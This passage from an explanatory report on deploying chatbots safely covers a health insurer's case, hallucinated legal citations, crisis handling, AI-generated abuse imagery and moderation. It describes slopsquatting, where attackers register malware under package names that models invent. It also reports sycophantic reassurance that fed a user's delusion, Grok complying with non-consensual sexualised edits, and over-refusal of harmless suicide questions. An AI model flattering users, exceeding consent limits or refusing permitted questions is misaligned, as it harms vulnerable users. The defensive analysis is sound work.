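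NPR also ran the questions through search engines. Chatbots left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though the test was lenient on search engines. They passed if at least one relevant link on the first page didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare. That is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as typical of everyday use, but it doesn't undermine the comparison, because chatbots and search engines got the same questions.

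Journalists found at least one "significant issue" in 45 per cent of the chatbot answers they rated for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Critics of chatbots quote this figure more often than any other. The journalists, at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and rated 2,709 answers.

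The most common significant issues were sourcing problems, such as a link that didn't support the claim. These appeared in 31 per cent of answers, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other chatbots. The raters worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and the products have changed a good deal since the study. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in its earlier study to 37 per cent in this one.

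Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding problems with sourcing, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports much better results. In February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news in six regions. The best three answered more than 93 per cent correctly. Average accuracy in Hindi was only 79.3 per cent, mostly because the chatbots failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page on a similar subject. When the researchers asked for free-form answers instead, accuracy dropped by 16 or 17 percentage points.

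The researchers then added one small false detail to each question. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19 per cent, while Grok 4 kept 70 per cent. This is probably the most useful result for the insurer, because worried people often get details wrong. For example, a member who asks "How long after my ibuprofen should I take the warfarin?" has assumed the combination is safe.

### Invented court cases

Court filings are a rare public record of people who believed a false answer and acted on it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. More recently, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute because three filings contained fictitious citations, and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge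 Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 during the year, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

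In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, a statistically significant increase over earlier models. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from that model would have a 49 per cent chance of containing at least one invented case.

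Both findings could be right. Lawyers may have moved to better tools or started checking the output, while the free models improved little. Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, who are more likely to depend on a free model and less likely to have access to a legal database. The count also covers only what courts noticed and wrote about, and Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* states that it leaves out other fake citations.

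Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch these errors. They planted five kinds of mistake in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, check the excerpts.

| Mistake | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case is real but doesn't support the argument | 84.0% |
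| The quotation is inexact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A simple lookup can find the invented cases, but someone has to read the opinion to discover that a real case doesn't support the argument. Better checking may therefore remove the obvious errors and leave the ones that are harder to spot.

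### When an invented name becomes a security flaw

Programmers usually install some ready-made code, in bundles called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. At first this is only a nuisance, because the installation fails.

The mistake becomes dangerous because models tend to repeat it. An attacker can ask a model thousands of programming questions, note the package names it invents, and upload malicious code under one of them. The registries require only an email address to open an account, and they don't vet a newcomer's code before publishing it. When a developer later gets the same recommendation and installs the package, the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting", and it doesn't require the attacker to tamper with the model or contact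 the victim.

In April 2026, Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the software packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so a malicious package uploaded under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov estimates that a similar search for names would cost an attacker about $1,160.

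Attackers have made little use of this so far. Within six months, people had registered real packages under about 1 per cent of the invented names, and not all of those packages were malicious. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, and someone registered another with malware after the test. Churilov's earlier list of names had been accidentally public for six months, which made no detectable difference to how quickly people registered the names.

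The danger may grow as coding agents install packages without asking anyone. Kovacs (2026), in *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports a demonstration in which researchers used names invented by AI to run their own code through popular AI assistants, without attacking real users.

Developers can check that a package exists before installing it, and *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to block invented names while the model is still writing. These checks stop invented names that nobody has registered, which are harmless, but can let through names that an attacker has registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 suspicious package names, half of which existed in the registry. A company gets much better protection by restricting its agents to packages its staff have approved, though developers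 then have to wait for approval when they need a new package.

A security team can work on an error once an attacker can predict it and take control of whatever it points to. An attacker could exploit an invented telephone number or web address in the same way. The warfarin mistake gives an attacker nothing to register, so the controls for it have to come from elsewhere.

### Sources, stated uncertainty and human checks

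The usual remedy for false answers is to have the model look up documents and answer from them. Much of the evidence is encouraging. In the Stanford audit, models that found the right article almost always gave the right answer, and over 70 per cent of the errors came from finding no suitable page or using the wrong one. An insurer's model that searches one approved drug reference has a far easier task than a chatbot that searches the whole web.

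But citing a source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that a Westlaw research tool cited a paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The study's published version put the error rates of such legal tools at 17 to 33 per cent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). NPR cites a finding that the linked sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A link can be worse than no link if the reader takes it as proof without opening it.

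Correct information may also fail to reach the model. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections. If a chatbot may answer only from approved documents, it must turn away a member whose medicine isn't in them.

Models can also decline to answer instead of guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that common tests encourage guessing, since a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1 per cent of questions and got 75 per cent wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave almost as many correct answers and got only 26 per cent wrong, but it declined 52 per cent of the questions.

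Expressing doubt in the right place is harder. In the Stanford audit, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 per cent of the false details but chose the right answer only 55 per cent of the time. Meta AI's caveats were accurate, but they came in the sixth paragraph, where a hurried reader would have missed them. People learn to skip a warning that a chatbot attaches to every reply. The insurer's chatbot should state any danger first and keep its warnings for the cases that need them.

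Human review is the remaining safeguard, but it failed in the court cases because the lawyers who were supposed to check the text trusted it. Reviewing everything also takes a lot of time. By the insurer's earlier estimate, its chatbot gives 60,000 answers about cover a month, of which 300 are wrong. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 1,000 hours and would read 199 correct answers for every wrong one, which makes it hard to stay alert. Checking only the 2 per cent that concern expensive treatment, where a wrong answer could ruin someone, would take 20 hours and catch perhaps six errors.

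The argument for human review is much stronger when software makes a decision than when it only explains something. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. This review is a useful check only if the clinician has enough time and authority to disagree with the software.

### Medical questions, crises and delusions

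Unsafe advice may contain no false statements. A chatbot can give accurate information about sleeping pills to someone who is planning to misuse them, or kindly agree with a person who is losing touch with reality. The context that makes such a reply dangerous may have appeared much earlier in the conversation or not at all.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical journal report, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to give up table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide for three months and arrived in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide, which is a reasonable answer for some cleaning products. The model may have treated the man's question about food as a question about chemistry.

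A controlled experiment suggests that this kind of misunderstanding is common. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, chosen at random, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than the control group.

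The participants often left out important symptoms and didn't always include the models' suggestions in their final answers. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The participants were acting out scenarios, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now several generations old. Newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the experiment shows why the insurer can't rely on a test in which experts write complete and orderly questions.

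The best-known figures on users in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column multiplies each share by the 800 million weekly users the company had at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
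| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that could change as it improved its methods. Still, they show that a share too small to notice in a random sample of a few hundred conversations can represent more than a million people a week. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause their distress, since many people come to it with existing troubles.

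OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The company wrote the test and chose hard cases, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in everyday use. The clinicians who helped to judge replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so there was often no single correct reply.

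### Why long conversations are riskier

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

Even a small error rate adds up over hundreds of messages, as it does over repeated attacks. The model can also become less reliable as the conversation goes on. After several hours, the text from which it predicts its next reply includes hundreds of its own agreeable answers, which make another one more likely. Developers have also traditionally trained safe behaviour mostly on short exchanges. In a very long conversation, the message in which the user first disclosed a plan may no longer fit in the text the model can take into account.

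Training can add to this when it rewards replies that users like, because people tend to like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs one such conversation. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He finally took the idea to Gemini, which did not have the earlier conversation as context, and it replied that the idea was very unlikely to be true.

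Brooks's case suggests a simple control: a separate model that reads the conversation from the beginning without taking part in it. A deployer can also limit the length of conversations or suggest a break. The insurer loses almost nothing by setting a limit, since few questions about a health plan need 200 messages. On a general-purpose product, however, a forced ending can feel like abandonment to someone who has just confided in the chatbot.

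### Crisis help, partial answers and age checks

When a filter detects signs of suicidal intent, the product can show a crisis line, switch to a more careful model or bring in a person. Many of these detections will be false alarms. If 0.15 per cent of users are at risk, a detector that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will raise about seven false alarms for every user it correctly flags. Showing a crisis line to everyone flagged does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do a great deal.

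When a chatbot responds to a harmless question about suicide by offering help, it should also answer the question. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. All three avoided answering the most dangerous questions directly, but Gemini was also the least likely to answer harmless ones, including requests for basic statistics. Someone worried about a brother, or a patient who has found the courage to describe a suicidal thought, can take a refusal as proof that nobody wants to hear about it.

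Partial answers are meant to avoid this. The chatbot might ask a frightened person whether they are safe now and who could be with them. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) reports that a model trained to give the most helpful safe answer was safer and more useful on ambiguous requests than one trained to either comply or refuse. Those tests mostly concerned dangerous knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about people in crisis. A partial answer also gives the model more chances to say something harmful than a fixed refusal does.

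To apply stricter rules to children, the company has to know which users are children. OpenAI began to roll out age prediction in January 2026. The system estimates age from an account's behaviour, applies the teenage settings when it is unsure, and lets adults prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system recognises 90 per cent of them but mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. Ten minors would get the adult version, and 45 adults, including some who turned to a chatbot because they wanted privacy, would have to prove their age or accept restrictions.

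OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent link accounts, set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. They can help families who already talk to each other. But Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got round them in minutes by logging out and making a new account. An alert can also be harmful if the child is afraid of that parent. Reviewers need a way to contact someone else in such cases, and software alone can't decide when to do so.

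### Lawsuits and companion-chatbot laws

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk long before, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

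These are the two sides' claims and not a court's findings, but they could both be true. If the model did recommend help 100 times and the conversations continued as the family describes, the crisis messages worked as designed and still failed to protect him. A company that measures success by how often it displays a crisis line would have missed that failure.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states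 on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI misled the public about its product, which may be easier to prove than the cause of a death. A family has to show that the chatbot's replies contributed to the death, often when there were other causes. A state can compare the company's advertising with its internal test results. Developers therefore have a legal reason to publish modest claims about safety, though some may instead test less and keep fewer records.

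California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots before courts had reached verdicts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. An operator must tell people that they are talking to software if they could reasonably think otherwise. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law is similar but shorter and has been in force since November 2025.

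SB 243 exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the insurer's chatbot, although a member in crisis may write to an insurer as readily as to a companion chatbot. From July 2027, covered operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. As with counts of banned accounts, a rise could reflect a more sensitive filter instead of more distress, and the law doesn't require operators to estimate how many people in crisis they missed.

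## Abusive images and text, and the special rules for child sexual abuse material

Most of the work described so far depends on people looking at harmful output. Testers try to produce it, reviewers label it, and researchers attach examples to their reports. With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual imagery of anyone under 18, each of these steps can be a crime. Kelley and colleagues cite a finding that CSAM was illegal in all but ten countries as of 2023, though definitions differ. In Britain, the ban covers images made with AI. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were either legally barred from testing whether a model could produce such images or took a serious legal risk by doing so.

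A security team normally wants proof of a flaw, but a finder who attached a child sexual abuse image to a report would be distributing it, and the engineer who opened the file would have a copy. Microsoft's security centre does not accept such reports and directs finders to the reporting feature inside the product or to a separate company form. Anyone who comes across such an image by accident should tell a hotline where it is, without saving or forwarding it.

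### Known images and new ones

Platforms find copies of known CSAM by hash matching. Software reduces each picture to a short string of digits, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images, so the platform doesn't need to hold those images. The hashes are "perceptual", meaning that a small change to the picture, such as resizing, alters only a few digits and the copy still matches.

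Suppose each hash has 64 binary digits, and the software treats two pictures as the same if no more than eight digits differ. If the digits of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would match about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. But the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports, shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes. About one harmless picture in 300 would match a hash on that list, which is why real systems use longer hashes. Allowing more digits to differ catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

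Hash matching works well when offenders share the same images repeatedly. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Companies reported 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48 per cent were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28 per cent were unique.

NCMEC can add a newly generated image's hash to the list after staff have reviewed the image at least three times, but this stops only later copies. In 2023, NCMEC received more than a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme. According to Kelley and colleagues, staff coped only because software could group the copies, which it couldn't have done with a million different images.

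### Substitutes for direct testing

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes the alternatives to direct testing as "indirect and imperfect". Potapov advises companies to bring in lawyers before any child-safety test and to design tests that never ask a model for abuse material.

Developers can start with the training data. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. He used hashes and classifiers to find 3,226 entries suspected of leading to CSAM, and child-protection organisations confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in 2024, but this did not change models already trained on images from the old list.

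A model trained on a dataset with no abuse material might also produce it, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Testers therefore check whether the model makes sexual images of adults and whether it makes realistic pictures of children, both of which are lawful in most places. If it does both, the developer has to assume that it might combine them. Some developers remove sexual images from the training data for this reason, although this also limits lawful uses.

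A filter can block any request that combines children with sexual content, including requests to edit an uploaded photograph. Engineers can test the filter with the image generator disconnected, so that a request it misses produces no image.

The remaining check is a classifier that looks for new abuse images among uploads and outputs. As with other filters for rare violations, most of what it flags is likely to be harmless, and a mistake can be devastating for the user. In 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. The police found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account, as the New York Times reported in 2022. The health insurer's members might upload photographs of a child's rash, so it would need specially trained reviewers for flagged files, and ordinary claims staff shouldn't open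 them.

US law requires online providers to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. More than 2,000 providers have registered to report, and just over 300 submitted reports in 2025. NCMEC names companies that sent at least 100 reports if more than half of those reports had too little information to show which police force should act. The 2025 list includes Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and X.AI, though NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026.

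### What the figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Its 2025 figure was 1.5 million, out of 21.3 million reports of all kinds. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 AI-linked reports after detecting possible CSAM in training datasets, and its reports contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or victim. A newer version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives a 2025 total of more than 400,000, apparently because it leaves out Amazon's reports.

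| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user engaged with or altered an abuse file using AI; no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| A user uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000+ |
| A company found CSAM in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other exploitation, for example through a chatbot | 3,000+ |
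| Link to AI, but too little information to classify | 200,000+ |

Half of these reports don't show how anyone used AI, and the rise since 2024 may partly reflect better detection and more reporting. Companies are also poor at recognising AI-generated material in what they report. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000.

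The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and has it removed, counts images that its analysts have assessed. IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. Both counts cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

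The 40 per cent rise starts from a low year. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14 per cent from 2024. Videos made up 3,443 of these, compared with only about 13 the year before, so the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

Reports grew much faster than files in 2025. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports containing realistic AI-made CSAM, up from 193. One report can cover a single image or hundreds. The 491 reports made up about 0.16 per cent of the 311,610 reports the IWF confirmed as containing or linking to CSAM that year. These numbers don't measure how much AI-made CSAM exists, because they depend on where analysts look. On one dark-web forum, analysts found 3,512 AI-made images in a month.

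Some victims report the images themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed that someone had faked a nude or sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may not have been made with AI.

### Britain's testing defence

Britain has begun to make direct testing lawful. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let ministers create a defence for authorised testers who would otherwise commit an offence by producing or possessing CSAM. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. Before the defence protects anyone, ministers must make regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorise each tester. They can set conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation,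 and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

These controls matter because a test would still produce illegal images whenever a safeguard failed. If a model complied with 1 per cent of requests, a test of 3,000 requests would produce about 30 images that the tester would have to keep secure. AISI wants the rules to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

A developer would learn much more from authorised testing than from component tests, but mainly about the model as released. Offenders can download an open-weight model and train it further on abuse images, and AISI accepts that checks before release can't fully prevent this. The Act also makes it an offence to make or supply a model adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years, but this offence was not yet in force in August 2026. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act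 2026* (2026) factsheet, it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers.

IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* argues that the law should require tests before release, not just permit them. This criticism is fair because a voluntary scheme will probably attract the developers who already take the most care.

### The Grok images

Sexual images of adults pose a different problem, because they are generally lawful if the person agreed, and a filter can't detect consent from a picture. In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, a chatbot made by its affiliate xAI. Users could also reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it. Many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly under the original pictures, where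 the person pictured and all their followers could see them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. The figure for children rests on 101 images in that sample, so sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and it didn't check whether they had consented or whether the original picture was already revealing. The New York Times arrived at a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, about 200,000 a day, among 4.4 million images posted over nine days.

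On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in replies. This made users easier to identify, but people could still pay to create the same abusive images, and the separate Grok app remained available. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such images where they were illegal.

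Reuters then had nine reporters upload photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and ask for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The sample is small, but the results show that the announced restrictions didn't cover every way of using the model.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. On 12 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and soon ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. On 3 February, French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices, and Britain's data protection regulator opened its own inquiry.

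The case also sped up British legislation. In 2025, Parliament had made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but the government had not brought the offence into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the Grok controversy prompted ministers to do so in February 2026.

### Removal duties and bans on "nudification"

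Of the laws passed or brought into force since 2025, some punish the user who makes or posts an image, some require the platform to remove it, and others ban the tool used to make it.

| Law | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes | In force 19 May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours | In force 19 May 2026 |
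| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Makes it a crime to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent | In force February 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Makes it a crime to make or supply a nudification tool | In force 29 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act amendment | Bans AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, or CSAM | Agreed May 2026, with compliance due by 2 December 2026 |
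| EU directive on violence against women | Requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm | National laws due by 14 June 2027 |

Under the Take It Down Act, a victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that they didn't consent to its publication. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. By comparison, platforms that removed material after a notice from NCMEC in 2025 took 2.6 days on average.

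The duty applies mainly to services that host users' content. It covers an image that Grok posts on X much more clearly than one that a private chatbot shows to a single user. That user may then send the image by email, which the Act exempts. The Act's removal rules therefore limit how far an image spreads but do little to stop anyone from making it.

NCMEC runs a separate service, also called Take It Down, for people who were under 18 in the picture. The service creates a hash of the image, and participating platforms look for matches. In 2025, it received more than 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos. It works for deepfakes too, but the victim needs a copy of the image.

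In Britain, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to make or supply a program or service for creating intimate deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence applies if a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing it for that use. A supplier has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the creation of images without consent. An app advertised for undressing classmates plainly falls within the offence, but it is less clear how a court would treat a general image editor. A developer that had received thousands of complaints and responded only by putting the feature behind a paywall would probably struggle to prove the defence.

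The same Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and to stop people uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) adds that the government can create a shared "do not share" list of such images, so platforms can recognise copies. UKTN describes chatbots as already covered by the rules on illegal content, while MLex describes them as "set to be" covered. Many parts of the Act didn't take effect when it became law on 29 April, so a deployer needs to check when each duty starts.

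### Hate and harassment in text

Abusive text is harder to define than CSAM, and hash lists help little because people can express the same hatred in endless ways. Kelley and colleagues cite a worldwide survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents reported experiencing online hate or harassment. They note that formal definitions of hate speech cover only part of this abuse, so platforms' policies vary.

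Whether a sentence is abusive often depends on context. "You should go home" is kind when a manager writes it to a nurse with a fever, but threatening when someone sends it to an immigrant neighbour. A slur can be an attack, a quotation in a complaint to an employer, or a word that members of a group use among themselves. Harassment may also depend on repetition, since two hundred unwanted messages can be terrifying even if each would only be rude on its own. A chatbot has the conversation as context, but it usually has no information about where the user will send the text or how many messages the recipient has already had.

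Microsoft's security centre lists content that promotes hatred or encourages discrimination under "Hate Speech", and slurs and insults under "Inappropriate Language". A filter that looks for offensive words would block a history lesson that quotes a slur from a racist poster, even if the lesson doesn't promote hatred, but would pass an essay in favour of denying housing to an ethnic group if it was politely worded.

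These errors affect some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The classifiers had learned from human labels, and people were less likely to label the tweets offensive when told about the dialect. For someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week, doubling a 1 per cent false positive rate would raise the weekly chance of at least one wrongful flag from 39 to 64 per cent.

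Moderation errors also vary by language. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Meta hired to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, found that the company had removed too many Arabic posts and too few Hebrew ones. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Arabic speakers lost legitimate posts, and people targeted by abuse in Hebrew got less protection. These studies concern social platforms and older classifiers, so their figures don't apply directly to current chatbots. Developers should still measure missed abuse and wrongful blocks in each language and major dialect, using samples labelled by native speakers.

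### The free-expression objection

Opponents of broad blocking argue that filters suppress lawful speech along with abuse. A filter can block novelists writing about violent bigots, teachers explaining consent to teenagers, and journalists quoting threats. In 2016, Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, and restored it only after an international outcry. People whose dialect a filter misclassifies may learn to avoid certain subjects without ever complaining.

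Civil liberties groups make a similar objection to the Take It Down Act. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The person who posted the image has no guaranteed right to reply before the platform removes it. With only 48 hours to decide, a small platform may remove everything reported to it. Critics fear that powerful people will use the law against satire and journalism. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use it "for myself too".

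Supporters of blocking reply that abuse also silences people. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself under every photograph she posts may stop posting, and a journalist who receives hundreds of threats may give up a story. Removing a picture by mistake is also easier to undo than leaving up an intimate image, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have copied it.

This reply is convincing for intimate images of identifiable people, since few legitimate purposes require a realistic fake nude of someone who hasn't agreed to it. A quick appeal process and a penalty for knowingly false removal requests would answer much of the objection to the 48-hour rule. The reply is weaker for text, where a filter often can't tell an attack from a discussion of one.

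The reasons for broadly blocking images of child sexual abuse don't justify blocking every conversation about it. A 14-year-old covered by a parent's health plan might tell the insurer's chatbot that her uncle has been touching her. A filter that checked only for a child and a sexual act would end the conversation. The chatbot should instead tell her that the abuse isn't her fault, ask whether she is safe now, and connect her with staff trained to help.

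## Taking in outside reports and rating their severity

The insurer's staff will not find every fault. A member who is a pharmacist may notice a dangerous answer before any reviewer does. The insurer's response then depends on what the pharmacist sends, who reads it and how serious they think it is. Security teams have decades of practice handling outside reports, but a model may not repeat its mistake when an engineer tries to reproduce it, and companies don't agree on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak.

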